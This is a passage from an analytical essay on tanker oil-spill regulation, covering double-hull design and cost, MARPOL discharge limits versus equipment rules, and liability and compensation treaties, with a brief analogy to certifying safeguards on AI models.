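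They could also become unstable in port. A double bottom raises the cargo and so the ship's centre of gravity, and liquid moving across a wide, partly filled tank makes a ship easier to tip. Four of the designs could lean over during loading or unloading, one by as much as 15 degrees, although none capsized in the worst simulated case. The National Academies mention several real incidents at terminals. Crews could prevent the problem by watching the levels in certain tanks.

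All these ships complied with the rules. About 60% of double-hull tankers under 160,000 deadweight tons had the layout in at least part of the cargo space. On the smaller ships it saved money because the rules on tank size required fewer crosswise walls. Those rules dated from the single-hull era, and neither Congress nor IMO had revised them for double hulls.

This weakens the tanker argument's premise that a hull is simple to specify and inspect. Regulators required one visible feature, a second hull, but the amount of oil lost in an accident depended on several. A surveyor could confirm that a tanker had its second hull and still pass a ship that would lose more oil in a severe accident than the ships it replaced. The mandate still helped on average, since even twice the outflow of a well-divided double hull was probably less than that of a single hull.

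### What real accidents show

*The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011) analyzed individual pollution incidents that the Coast Guard had investigated between 2001 and 2008. It used a tobit regression, a statistical method for quantities that can't fall below zero, such as the volume of a spill. Double hulls reduced the size of spills by an average of 62% in tanker accidents and 20% in tank barge accidents. The tanker result is broadly in line with the engineers' calculations, but the barge result is disappointing because the 1998 committee had expected barges to benefit at least as much as tankers.

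A study of spill size can't show whether double-hull ships have more or fewer accidents. If double-hull tankers spilled oil 2.6 times as often as single-hull tankers, the total spilled would be the same even if each spill were 62% smaller. For barges, spilling 1.25 times as often would cancel the reduction in size. Such a study could also understate the benefit of double hulls, because a set of pollution incidents may omit accidents in which the second hull kept all the oil in. In the worked example above, the double hull halves the expected loss, but the average spill is only 29% smaller.

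The Aframax data are useful because they include accidents without spills. Between 1991 and 2003, double-hull ships had 25 accidents per thousand ship-years, and single-hull ships with protectively placed ballast tanks had 23. Double hulls apparently did not make accidents less likely, but a smaller share of their accidents spilled oil, four of 53 compared with seven of 29 for the single-hull ships.

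By tonnage, though, the two types spilled similar amounts. Double-hull ships lost 0.17 tonnes per ship-year and single-hull ships with protective ballast lost 0.11, while the oldest type, without segregated ballast, lost 104. Papanikolaou and colleagues wondered whether regulators would have been so keen to phase out the single-hull ships with protective ballast had they known this. They also warned that one catastrophe can greatly change such figures. The first two groups had only 11 spills between them, too few to show which was safer, but the data do suggest that much of the improvement over the oldest ships was possible without a full double hull.

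The *Sanchi* burned and sank after a collision in 2018 despite its double hull. A double hull does not prevent collisions, and it offers little protection once the cargo is on fire. Such losses were already familiar when Congress passed OPA 90. The Tanker Advisory Center, a New York firm, attributed about half the oil that tankers spilled in 1988 and 1989 to ships that sank after an explosion, fire or bad weather, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Double Hulls, Officer Training Key Tanker Safety Issues* (1990). The firm couldn't say whether double hulls would have saved those ships.

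Double hulls also create hazards. Oil vapour can leak through a crack into the gap between the hulls and explode. DeCola reports that the ballast tanks can have more than eight times the coated area of those in an older single-hull ship, which gives owners more surface to protect from rust, and that stresses in the structure can be 30% higher. A neglected double hull may therefore become dangerous in ways that a new one isn't, and in 1998 most double-hull tankers were less than five years old.

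### Whether double hulls were worth the cost

The National Research Council estimated in 1998 that a double-hull tanker costs 9% to 17% more to build than a single-hull one and 5% to 13% more to run. At 1996 prices, a very large tanker cost $80.5 million with a double hull and $70 million with a single hull. The extra cost across the world fleet was about $1.5 billion a year. Spread over 15.7 billion barrels of oil, that is about 10 cents a barrel, or between 0.5% and 1% of the delivered price.

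Brown and Savage (1996), in *The economics of double-hulled tankers*, compared the cost of double hulls in US waters with the value of keeping oil out of the sea. In their most probable scenario, the benefits were 20% of the costs. Even when they assumed that double hulls would prevent every spill from a collision or grounding, and that each gallon would otherwise have done as much damage as a gallon from the *Exxon Valdez*, the benefits were less than half the costs.

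In the Council's own 1991 figures, the benefit of double hulls was also well below their cost. Double hulls would have kept 3,300 to 5,300 tonnes of oil out of US waters in a typical year. Past legal claims averaged around $30,000 a tonne, so preventing those spills would have been worth $99 million to $159 million, or 14% to 22% of the $712 million cost.

Brown and Savage may have overstated the cost. They put it at 14 cents a barrel, partly because they assumed that the fleet would have to grow by 2.43% to make up for lost cargo space. The Council thought that good design would largely avoid this loss. But even if the cost were 10 cents and nothing else changed, the benefits would be only 28% of the costs, up from 20%.

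Another reply is that legal claims leave out much of the harm to wildlife and to people who value an unspoiled coast. This is a fair criticism of the $30,000 figure, but it has less force against Brown and Savage's most favourable scenario, which already uses the damage from the *Exxon Valdez*. To reverse that result, a critic would have to value the harm at more than twice as much per gallon.

The best defence of the mandate is probably that it works like insurance. In a year as bad as the worst of the 1980s, when 40,000 tonnes of oil entered US waters, the cost of each tonne saved would fall to between $25,000 and $40,000. Estimates of clean-up and environmental costs in the 1991 study ran from $12,000 to $68,000 a tonne, so in such a year the double hull might pay for itself. People routinely pay more for insurance than they expect to claim, and a few cents a barrel is a small premium.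 But in the 1998 calculations, double hulls were less effective against very large spills, which the public most wants to insure against, than against ordinary ones.

The mandate therefore seems to have reduced spills at a price oil consumers would barely notice, but to have failed a conventional cost-benefit test. This supports the premise that mandated design prevented spills that liability would not have, since an owner who expected to pay $30,000 in claims per tonne spilled had no financial reason to spend $134,000 or more to keep a tonne from spilling. But if $30,000 was close to the true harm, the owner would have been right not to spend the money, so the case for the mandate depends on claims having fallen far short of the damage.

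### The mid-deck and other equivalent designs

The main alternative to the double hull was the mid-deck tanker. It has double sides but a single bottom, and a horizontal oil-tight deck divides the cargo into upper and lower tanks. The upper tanks sit above most grounding damage, and if the bottom is breached, sea pressure helps keep the oil in the lower tanks.

Suppose that a ship sits 20 metres deep in sea water with a density of 1.025 tonnes per cubic metre, and carries oil with a density of 0.85. The sea pushes up on the bottom with the weight of 20 × 1.025 = 20.5 tonnes per square metre. In an ordinary tank, oil 28 metres deep pushes down with 23.8 tonnes, so a hole in the bottom lets oil out until the column has dropped to about 24 metres, a loss of 14%. If a mid-deck limits the lower column to 12 metres, the oil pushes down with only 10.2 tonnes, and water comes in instead. (The example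 ignores tides, waves and the pressure of gas in the tank.)

The 1991 committee estimated that the mid-deck design with double sides would perform slightly better than the double hull, at a somewhat higher cost. But it was less proven, and a crack in the deck or an open valve between the tanks would stop it from working. Because it has only one layer of steel under the cargo, it might also lose some oil in a slow grounding that would cause no spill from a double hull.

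Supporters of the mid-deck resented the American rule. One, named Gray, joked to tanker owners about "the 535 naval architects in the U.S. Congress", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Tanker Industry Progressing in Clearing Up Operations*. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Alternatives to Double Hull Tank Vessel Design, Oil Pollution Act of 1990*, a report to Congress, recommended studying new designs further but not changing the act to allow them. An owner who wanted to keep the American trade therefore had little reason to build a mid-deck tanker, even if IMO would accept it.

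The case for allowing equivalents is that engineers can look for the cheapest way to protect the cargo. If a rule required a minimum probability of zero outflow, for example, a designer could make the double bottom deeper near the bow and the side tanks narrower towards the stern, instead of using the same gap everywhere. The National Academies add that a performance standard based on expected outflow would have exposed the weakness of many ships with only one cargo tank across their width. Regulators could also tighten the standard later without redesigning the ship themselves.

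The 1998 committee expected such a standard to take several years to write. In that time, shipyards would deliver more defective ships with decades of service ahead of them, so the National Academies recommended interim rules if necessary. Regulators also have to decide which designs count as equivalent. A double hull prevents more small spills, but a mid-deck may lose less oil in a violent grounding. IMO's guidelines combine zero, mean and extreme outflow into a single index, and the weights can determine which design passes.

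## Why equipment rules were obeyed when discharge limits were not

Under MARPOL, governments tried to reduce operational discharges by limiting how much oil crews could pump overboard and by requiring owners to fit equipment that left little oil to pump. Almost every owner fitted the equipment, but many crews kept breaking the limits. In *Regime Design Matters* (1994), the political scientist Ronald Mitchell used this contrast to study why people obey treaties. An abridged version appears in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2007).

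The discharges put about twice as much oil into the sea as accidents did, but in small amounts on thousands of voyages, often with only the crew as witnesses. Mitchell infers their total from the residue in an average ship's tanks and the volume of oil shipped. Regulators could not observe this larger source of tanker pollution, which counts against the tanker argument's premise that they can observe results well enough to correct their rules.

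### Three limits on discharges

The OILPOL convention of 1954 capped the oil content of discharges within 50 miles of a coast at 100 parts per million, and in 1962 governments extended the cap to new tankers in all waters. Oil companies expected compulsory equipment to come next. Shell promoted a cheaper method called load-on-top. The crew collects the oily water in one tank, lets the oil float up, drains off the water underneath and loads the next cargo on top of what remains. This method required no new equipment, but the drained water exceeded the cap, so the companies pressed governments to express the limit differently.

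In 1969 governments agreed on three limits, which took effect in 1978 and became part of MARPOL. Within 50 miles of land, a discharge could leave no visible trace of oil on the water. Farther out, a ship could release no more than 60 litres of oil per mile. That limit is now 30 litres per nautical mile, according to the National Academies' *Oil in the Sea IV* (2022). The total discharged on each ballast voyage could not exceed 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity.

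The voyage limit for a ship that carries 100,000 tonnes is 6.7 tonnes of oil. If 0.4% of the cargo clings to the tanks, the crew has 400 tonnes of waste oil and must keep more than 98% of it out of the sea. The rate limit of 60 litres a mile is much weaker by itself. It would let the ship release all 400 tonnes, or about 470,000 litres at a density of 0.85 tonnes per cubic metre, over some 7,800 miles. At that rate, the ship would reach the voyage limit after only 130 miles.

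The coastal rule was hard to enforce, even though any visible slick from a ship counted as a violation and the country that detected it could prosecute in its own courts. Officials had to patrol wide areas of sea, and they often could not tell which ship had left a slick. Even with aerial photographs, they frequently failed to get a conviction.

Farther out, officials also couldn't tell from seeing oil in the water how many litres a ship was releasing per mile. They had to send their evidence to the flag state, because only its courts could hear the case. Flag states had little reason to be strict, since owners could move their ships, and the registration fees, to a more lenient country.

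The voyage limit made it possible to check ships in port. A tanker that arrived to load with completely clean tanks had almost certainly washed them out at sea, so inspectors could presume a violation. But the loading ports were in oil-exporting countries, most of which had little interest in marine pollution, and a port that inspected ships risked losing business to a neighbour that didn't. An oil industry official told Mitchell in 1991 that there was no record of anyone using the 1/15,000 rule in a prosecution.

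The penalties for getting caught were also small. Between 1983 and 1990, coastal and port states convicted and fined fewer than a third of the violators they detected in their territorial seas, and from 1975 on the average fine never exceeded $7,000. These figures imply an expected fine of less than about $2,300 even for a crew certain to be detected, and most crews could expect not to be caught.

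### Mitchell's comparison

Mitchell compared discharge limits and equipment requirements that the same governments had written into the same treaty, for the same ships, over roughly the same years. Differences in national power or attitudes to pollution should therefore not explain a difference in compliance. If anything, the discharge limits should have been obeyed more, because governments had adopted them unanimously and they were cheaper to meet. Several important shipping and shipbuilding countries had opposed the equipment requirements, and one analyst predicted in 1978 that compliance with the requirement for segregated ballast tanks would be "negligible".

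Obeying the discharge limits could also save money, whereas segregated ballast tanks added to costs, but the saving went to whoever owned the cargo. According to Mitchell's 1995 case study, careful operation could save $17,000 a voyage in recovered oil, while the tanks added $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, on top of about $5 million to the price of a ship. (Spread over 300 voyages, $5 million comes to about $16,700 each before interest, so the $1,500 is presumably net of some saving, such as recovered oil.) Oil companies usually owned the oil they carried. Independent shipowners, who ran two-thirds of the fleet, were paid according to how much oil they loaded and lost nothing if some of it went overboard.

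In oil company surveys from 1972 to 1977, the companies' own tankers cut their discharges sharply as oil prices rose, but still released about three times the coming legal limit. Independent tankers released about 30 times the limit. For a ship carrying 100,000 tonnes, that is about 20 tonnes a voyage for a company tanker and 200 for an independent one.

Almost all large tankers complied with the equipment rules. Mitchell used a register of those in service at the end of 1991. Tankers built in 1979 or earlier had to have either segregated ballast tanks or crude oil washing, and 94% did. Those built from 1980 to 1982 had to have segregated ballast tanks, and 98% did. Later tankers had to have both technologies, and 98% did.

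High compliance could be a coincidence if owners would have fitted the equipment anyway. Mitchell calls compliance "treaty-induced" only when the treaty's checks and penalties caused it. Crude oil washing is a mixed case because it saved a tanker's operator about $9,000 a voyage, and many oil companies adopted it before they had to. Owners also put it on 95% of the large tankers built between 1980 and 1982, though the rules required only segregated ballast on those ships. Segregated ballast is a better test because it earned the shipowner nothing. Owners of older ships could choose between the two, and they fitted crude oil washing on 89% and segregated ballast on 36% (some ships had both). When segregated ballast became compulsory, the figure rose to 98%.

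Mitchell's explanation starts with the number of chances to break each rule. A tanker that makes ten trips a year for 30 years has 300 chances to exceed the voyage limit, and each time the crew can do so without anyone else's agreement. Its owner decides only once whether to build it without segregated ballast, and would need a shipyard, a classification society and an insurer to agree. The classification society can refuse to certify the ship, which then can't get insurance.

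Equipment violations were also easier to catch. An inspector who arrives a day after a discharge may find nothing, but a ship without the required ballast tanks will still lack them at the next port, and it is obviously the offender. Inspectors in oil-importing countries, where voters cared about beaches, could check for the tanks during the safety inspections they already made. MARPOL let them detain a ship without going to court. A detained tanker lost thousands of dollars a day, and a forced refit could cost millions. An owner who paid for the tanks could also be fairly confident that competitors were paying too, whereas a captain who obeyed the discharge limits had good reason to think that others were cheating.

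Tankers probably still obeyed the equipment rules substantially more often than the discharge limits, but nobody measured compliance with both in the same year by the same method. The discharge surveys ended in 1977, a year before the limits took legal effect, so for later years Mitchell relied on slicks, oiled seabirds, violation reports and expert judgement. Studies by the National Academy of Sciences assumed that 50% of tankers were breaking the voyage limit in 1981 and 15% to 20% in 1989. If the later assumption was right, 80% to 85% of tankers were complying by then, not so far below the 94% for equipment. Some of that improvement may have come from the equipment itself, since a ship with clean ballast and well-washed tanks has less oil to get rid of. The 1991 register also leaves out ships that owners had scrapped, perhaps to avoid a refit.

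### Whether the treaty asked for much

High compliance can also mean that a rule is easy to follow. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised this objection in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), replying to scholars who had concluded from high compliance rates that enforcement hardly mattered. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect everyone to break. If most treaties demand only small changes, a high average rate of compliance is little evidence of how governments would treat a demanding one.

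A treaty's depth can be measured by how far it requires countries to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties need stronger punishments, as a model of a trade agreement shows. Two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Both gain, but each could gain more for a while by cheating, and as the cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. If one country cheats, the other can suspend the agreement. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent suspension can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

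The treaty's demand for segregated ballast was not shallow, because it changed what shipowners built. They avoided segregated ballast when they had an alternative and fitted it when they didn't. This gives Mitchell a good answer to the objection that compliance was high only because shipowners already wanted to do what the treaty required.

It does little to answer the claim about enforcement, though, and Downs and colleagues cite the tanker case in support of their own view. They point out that the equipment rules carried much stronger penalties than the discharge limits, including detention at a cost of some $20,000 a day. Mitchell puts more weight on prevention. Few countries detained ships, and if fear of detention had been the main motive, some owners should have tested the rules early on to find out who would enforce them, but apparently none did. However, an owner buying a ship that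 will last 30 years may not want to experiment, and detentions would also be rare if the threat worked. The evidence can't distinguish between the two explanations, and both depend on other people being able to see whether the ship has the tanks.

Selection also affected what the treaty required. The 1973 text required segregated ballast only on tankers above 70,000 tons built from 1980 onwards. Owners had just been through a building boom, so for most of them the expense was years away. When the United States proposed in 1977 to extend the requirement to all tankers, and threatened to act alone, most governments objected that refitting old ships would be too expensive. Refitting would also have cut the ships' cargo capacity by about 15%. Greece, Norway and Sweden liked the idea because a shortage of capacity would put their idle tankers back to work. The compromise of 1978 let existing ships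 use crude oil washing instead. Owners complied almost universally, but negotiators had already softened the rule where compliance would have been most expensive.

*Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Mitchell 2006) addresses a broader version of this difficulty. The nature of a problem influences both the rules that governments write and how well people obey them. A limited number of factories made the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, while millions of people could trade in endangered species, so governments wrote different enforcement provisions for the two treaties and had a much easier task with the ozone treaty. The tanker study avoids part of this difficulty by comparing two rules for one kind of pollution. It doesn't show that equipment rules would work as well where there is no small group of builders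 and insurers, or no equipment that solves the problem.

### Compliance and the effect on pollution

Compliance means that behaviour matches the rule, while a rule's effect is the difference it makes to pollution compared with what would have happened without it. A rule can have one without the other. If everyone already does what a rule requires, compliance is perfect but the rule has no effect. A crew that cuts its discharge from 400 tonnes to 20 still breaks a limit of 6.7 tonnes, even though it has prevented 95% of the pollution.

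Mitchell counted how many tankers had segregated ballast tanks and crude oil washing equipment, and inferred the effect on oil discharges from that. The inference is reasonable because fitting and using the equipment should reduce discharges at least as much as obeying the limits would, and most experts agreed that discharges had declined since MARPOL took effect. He conceded that the equipment may have cost more than the reduction in pollution was worth.

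Later estimates don't settle the size of the effect, because they assume that crews obey the rules and so can't show whether they do. A National Academies committee put worldwide discharges of cargo oil from tankers at 7,400 tonnes a year in 2003 and 1,730 in 2020, a fall of more than 75%, as the last ships without segregated ballast left service. Both are tiny compared with the million tons or more a year that tankers once discharged. But the committee had no data on violations, so it calculated what tankers would discharge if every crew complied. Its chair and vice-chair, Tikka and Levine (2022), also warned in their briefing on *Oil in the Sea IV* that the figures for operational discharges assume full compliance.

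Counts of floating tar provide some evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty about what they pumped overboard. The National Academies cite Peters and Siuda (2014), who reported fewer tar balls in the Sargasso Sea than in the 1960s and 1970s and regarded this as a long-term result of the treaties on tank washing and discharge. The counts can't separate the effect of equipment from that of the price of oil, but they make it hard to argue that owners merely claimed to comply.

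Illegal discharges continue, however, including from ships that carry the required equipment. Many involve bilge water from the engine room, which segregated ballast tanks don't affect. For bilge water, MARPOL requires a filter with a device that automatically stops the discharge when the water exceeds the legal oil limit. The treaty text, in a compendium from the Marine Mammal Commission, a US agency, also forbids adding chemicals to get around the discharge conditions, so the drafters evidently expected some crews to try. A crew can also pump the water straight into the sea without running it through the filter.

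The German broadcaster DW and its partners used satellite images from the monitoring group SkyTruth to find hundreds of probable bilge dumps in 2021, according to IIMS's *DW investigation reveals bilge pump dumping at sea is a bigger problem*. SkyTruth estimated that ships could be dumping more than 200,000 cubic metres of oily water a year. Even if only 1% of that were oil, it would come to about 1,700 tonnes, more than six times the 270 tonnes that the National Academies calculated all large ships would discharge from their bilges if they fully complied with the rules. The motive is much the same as for tank washings. A mariner quoted by the Rainforest Journalism Fund said that crews want to do as little as possible in port because it is the most expensive part of a voyage, and doubted that ports had enough inspectors to check the oil record books.

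Satellites have made discharges easier to see but not much easier to punish. The European Court of Auditors' *EU actions tackling sea pollution by ships* (2025) criticised member states for underusing their surveillance tools. *EU Auditors find the Union is not doing enough to prevent pollution* reports that in 2022 and 2023 member states received alerts about 7,731 possible spills, acted on fewer than half and confirmed pollution in 7% of cases. Some alerts may have been false, but officials arrived too late to check others, so the number of real spills is unknown. The alerts also don't show whether a tanker was responsible.

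*The State of Shipping and Oceans* (2023), a report by the campaign group Seas At Risk, attributes 90% of the oil that ships discharge to deliberate illegal dumping. The percentage is uncertain because nobody has measured the total. Even if it is right, it doesn't mean that the equipment rules failed, because illegal dumping could make up most of what remains after a very large fall in discharges.

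### When equipment can stand in for observed harm

Segregated ballast tanks and bilge filters are both compulsory, and an inspector can confirm that a ship has either one. Separate tanks keep ballast water clean without any effort from the crew, so an inspector who sees them can be fairly sure the ballast water will be clean on every later voyage. A bilge filter works only if the crew uses it, so enforcing the filter rule still requires someone to monitor discharges, or at least check the record book, which the crew fills in.

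Regulators did not need to monitor ballast water because they already knew why it was oily. Crews put it in dirty cargo tanks, and engineers could work out what would happen if it had its own tanks instead. But this knowledge covered only one kind of pollution, and separate ballast tanks could make the spill from a grounding larger.

Regulators can check equipment instead of observing harm only if they already know that the equipment reduces the harm when people use it as they actually do. Otherwise inspectors may report almost perfect compliance while the harm continues, and regulators who can't observe the harm will have no way to find out. Likewise, an inspector's report that a required safeguard was installed on an AI model would be evidence of safety only if the safeguard was already known to reduce harm in actual use.

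## How liability for tanker spills works

Liability doesn't require a regulator to know which equipment works, because people who must pay for spills have a reason to prevent them by whatever means is cheapest. But victims first have to find someone to sue, prove their case and collect the money, which was hard after the *Torrey Canyon* wreck. The ship flew the Liberian flag, and its charterer was a British oil company. According to Hartje (1984), in *Oil Pollution Caused by Tanker Accidents*, even finding the right court was so difficult that the parties settled. The British and French governments recovered part of their clean-up costs, and other victims got nothing.

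### Who pays under the treaties

The Civil Liability Convention of 1969 and its 1992 replacement make the owner of a tanker strictly liable, so victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The IOPC Funds' *Explanatory Note* (2025) lists the few exceptions, including acts of war, grave natural disasters and sabotage by outsiders.

The treaties also channel claims to the registered owner. Under the 1992 text, victims can't sue the crew, pilot, ship's manager or charterer, though the owner may try to recover money from others afterwards. Victims therefore know whom to sue, but Faure and Wang think this helps them little, because a registered owner is easy to find. In their view, channelling also removes the incentive for others to be careful. For example, a charterer who picks a cheap, badly run ship faces no claim from the people whose beach the ship pollutes.

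In return for strict liability, owners got a limit on what they pay. The limit depends on the ship's gross tonnage, a measure of its internal volume. Owners lose it only if they meant to cause the damage, or acted recklessly and knew that damage would probably result. Any tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of persistent oil, such as crude, must have insurance up to the limit and carry a certificate proving it. Victims can claim directly from the insurer. The usual insurers are protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, mutual associations in which shipowners cover one another's liabilities. Thirteen clubs insure about 90% of the world's tanker tonnage.

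At the 1969 conference, shipping countries such as Greece and Norway wanted the cargo owner to pay for spills, while Japan, a large oil importer, wanted the shipowner to pay. Faure and Wang report that delegates voted 25 to 13 to make the shipowner liable, and only 22 to 17 to make that liability strict. They reached this compromise after Belgium proposed a fund financed by the oil industry.

That fund, which governments set up in 1971 and replaced in 1992, pays victims when the damage exceeds the owner's limit, when the owner and insurer can't pay, or when the owner is exempt. It doesn't cover acts of war, so if the explosion on the *Caroline Bezengi* was one, victims can recover nothing under these treaties. The money comes from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea. In its 2024 levy, the Fund charged them £30 million for the *Marine Honour* spill, or about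 2 pence per tonne of oil received. The Supplementary Fund, agreed in 2003, provides more money in countries that join it.

The table shows the current limits for one spill. The treaties set them in Special Drawing Rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, and the dollar figures use the March 2025 exchange rate.

| Source of money | Who pays | Limit for one spill | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
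| 1992 Civil Liability Convention | Shipowner, through the insurer | $6.0 million (up to 5,000 gross tons) to $119.3 million (140,000 or more) | 145 |
| 1992 Fund | Oil receivers | $269.7 million, including the owner's share | 122 |
| Supplementary Fund | Oil receivers | $997 million, including both of the above | 33 |

Between the two sizes, the owner's limit rises by $838 for each gross ton. No spill had involved the Supplementary Fund by April 2025. The 1992 Fund handles many small claims as well as large ones. IOPC Funds (2025) reports that it had paid 34,063 claims from the *Princess Empress* spill and rejected 3,512. Few of those claimants could have afforded to sue a foreign shipowner.

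### The *Prestige* claims

The damage from the *Prestige* spill of 2002 far exceeded the compensation available under the treaties. The ship measured 42,820 gross tons, which limited its owner's liability to €22.8 million, and the total available with the Fund's money was €171.5 million (IOPC Funds, 2016). The owner's insurer, the London P&I Club, covered the owner's share. The Fund paid Spain's government about €114 million and later paid €27.2 million into a Spanish court. The court distributed €51.7 million from that money and the owner's share (IOPC Funds, 2022).

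Spain's Supreme Court put the damage at €1,439 million (IOPC Funds, 2019), of which €885 million was for losses and €554 million for environmental and moral damage. Even if all the treaty money had gone to claimants in the Spanish case, it would have covered only 12% of the award, leaving €1,268 million unpaid.

Spain tried to get the rest from the insurer, the London P&I Club. Spain's Supreme Court ordered the captain and the club to pay (Insurance Journal, *Spain Supreme Court Orders $1.7B Compensation for 2002 Prestige Oil Spill*, 2018), with the club's share capped at $1 billion (Foo, 2022). The club had already complained that Spain's courts were bypassing the convention (London P&I Club, 2017). In 2023 an English court refused to register the Spanish judgment, because under earlier English rulings the club owed Spain nothing until the shipowner had paid (Cyprus Shipping News, *Prestige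 oil spill aftermath continues to linger*, 2023). The dispute was back before the Court of Appeal 22 years after the ship sank (*Judgment Summary*, 2024). The Fund and France have also sued the ship's classification society, the American Bureau of Shipping, and both have appealed a February 2025 judgment (IOPC Funds, 2025).

The treaties don't always leave victims so short. For the *Erika* spill, €184.8 million was available, and the Fund had been paying approved claims in full since April 2003, according to the IOPC Funds' *2009 English Incident Report* (2009). Victims of a spill like the *Prestige* would also fare better today in a country that belongs to the Supplementary Fund, whose ceiling of $997 million would roughly cover the €885 million of losses at 2018 exchange rates. The other €554 million would probably go unpaid, because for environmental damage the treaties cover only lost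 profits and the cost of reasonable restoration.

### Higher stakes in the United States

OPA 90 raised the federal liability limit for tankers from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton, with a minimum of $10 million for tankers above 3,000 tons (Price, 1991, *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem*). Congress has since raised the limit again. At $1,200 per ton, the owner of a ship of 140,000 gross tons could owe $168 million. The 1969 convention capped an owner's liability at about $18 million, according to Steamship Mutual.

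The federal limit gave owners little protection, because Congress let states set their own liability rules. In *On the optimal environmental liability limit for marine oil transport*, Jin and Kite-Powell (1999) counted at least 21 coastal states with unlimited liability in 1998. They concluded that owners had to assume their liability would be unlimited in most, if not all, cases.

American law also covers more kinds of harm. Governments can claim natural resource damages, which cover injury to wildlife and habitats as well as their restoration. In *Global Compensation for Oil Pollution Damages*, Boyd (2004) considers these provisions an effective deterrent and recommends them to other countries. Businesses can claim for financial losses even if no oil touched their property, and an insurance broker asked Price why a bait and tackle shop could not sue if a fisherman can.

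Ship operators must hold a certificate of financial responsibility, which shows that they or a guarantor can pay up to the federal liability limit. The P&I clubs, which are shipowners' mutual insurers, resisted acting as guarantors. A broker explained that a guarantor would have to pay regardless of the policy's terms, even if the spill happened near a port the policy excluded. California separately required proof of $500 million in cover, due to rise to $1 billion by 2000.

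Even before the act passed, five large companies (Shell, Elf, Petrofina, A.P. Moller and Teekay) responded by barring their ships from American ports, except for an offshore terminal in Louisiana. Shell later announced plans to cut its fleet from 90 vessels to 50 and stop carrying oil for others. Critics warned that higher liability might cause more spills, because the companies with the most to lose would quit and be replaced by those with the least.

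This is a serious objection, but Price was reporting in 1991, when companies had an interest in making the law look unworkable. Other companies stayed and took precautions. Chevron bought $1.9 billion of insurance, and Exxon's shipping company built a database of every federal and state rule it had to follow. One consultancy estimated that insurance of up to $1 billion could add 35 to 55 cents to the cost of a ton of imported oil, or roughly 5 to 8 cents a barrel, which seems too little to end the trade. Still, the departures strengthen the case for design standards, because a double-hull rule applies to any company that replaces Shell.

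### Why liability alone falls short

Economists often treat liability and regulation as alternatives. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, explains why using both can be better, in a model published in a journal the following year. Suppose that a firm spends x on safety, that p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and that an accident would cause harm h. Society wants the firm to minimise

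x + p(x) × h

But if the firm has assets y, and victims sue with probability q, the firm minimises

x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)

Under liability, a firm spends too little on safety if it can't pay for the harm it causes or might never be sued. A regulator can require it to spend more, but doesn't know how much harm each firm could cause, so it has to set the same standard for all of them. That standard is too strict for safe firms and too lax for dangerous ones.

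In Shavell's numerical example, the probability of an accident falls exponentially with spending, and firms could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. The most dangerous firm should spend about $92. If it has $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued, it acts as if the harm were only $30,000 and spends about $80. If regulation is used alone, the best standard is $86.12, which is ideal for a firm that could cause $55,000 of harm. The best standard to use alongside liability depends on how well liability works:

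| Firm's assets | Chance of being sued | Best standard | Firms that spend more because of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All |

When liability works well, the regulator can set a low standard that spares safe firms unnecessary expense, because the threat of a lawsuit makes dangerous firms take more precautions than the standard requires. If that threat is too weak to change what firms do, the standard has to require every precaution the regulator wants them to take.

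Liability can do almost nothing to prevent operational discharges, because they are hard to trace to a ship. A large accidental spill is easy to trace, but the owner may be unable to pay for the damage. Tankers therefore seem to need design standards for both kinds of pollution.

The choice between liability and regulation also depends on who knows more about the risk. Faure and Wang argue that governments can study tanker design more efficiently than small shipowners, who can't afford the research and whose rivals would copy the results. In an extension of Shavell's example, only the regulator knows the true size of part of the harm. If firms expect that part to be $10,000 and it is actually $20,000, the best standard rises from $70 to $81. If it is zero, the regulator should set no standard, because firms are already too cautious. Regulators can miss things too, as they did with double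 hulls that had only one tank across. As Shavell notes in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), regulation has running costs even when nothing goes wrong, whereas courts act only after harm.

### Limits and one-ship companies

In Shavell's formula, a legal limit on liability has the same effect as a lack of assets. An owner who can owe at most $100 million has no financial reason to prevent a $1 billion spill more carefully than a $100 million one. The Fund doesn't restore the incentive, because oil receivers pay by the tonne whether they hire good ships or bad ones. Shipowners have voluntarily agreed to reimburse some of the Fund's costs, including half of any payment by the Supplementary Fund, which restores a little of the incentive.

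The usual defence of limits on liability is that nobody would insure an unlimited risk. In 1969 the insurance industry considered liability above about $17 million uninsurable. Hartje found this unconvincing, noting that cover had reached $100 million by 1979. By 1991 most insurance clubs offered up to $1 billion, so the argument justified some limit, but not one nearly so low. In Jin and Kite-Powell's economic model, liability should be unlimited if shipping is competitive, as most researchers believe it is. A limit might make sense if tanker owners had enough market power to restrict the supply of shipping. In 1969, limits also helped make strict liability politically acceptable to shipping countries.

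Removing the liability limit would not help much if the owner could not pay the damages. Many tankers belong to companies that own no other ship, so the company's main asset may sink along with the cargo. Hartje compares a modern tanker worth $40 million with damage of $200 million to $300 million in some accidents. After OPA 90, some owners split their fleets into one-ship companies to protect their assets. Higher liability can therefore make owners harder to collect damages from instead of more careful.

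Compulsory insurance works well up to the insured amount, because victims can claim directly from the insurer however the owner has arranged its companies. It fails when a ship is uninsured. The IOPC Funds' *The Potential Impact of Sanctions on the International Liability and Compensation Regime* (2026) reports that the Funds' director has repeatedly expressed concern about this risk.

Insurance preserves an owner's incentive to be careful only if dangerous ships cost more to insure. Around 1980 they often didn't. The clubs set premiums for an owner's whole fleet and collected no information about the safety equipment or hiring practices of individual ships. A club representative told a British parliamentary inquiry that it would be "impertinent" to tell a company like BP how to crew its ships. The clubs did require each ship to have a classification certificate, but Hartje reports that these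 were seldom updated.

### Fines for spills and fines for broken rules

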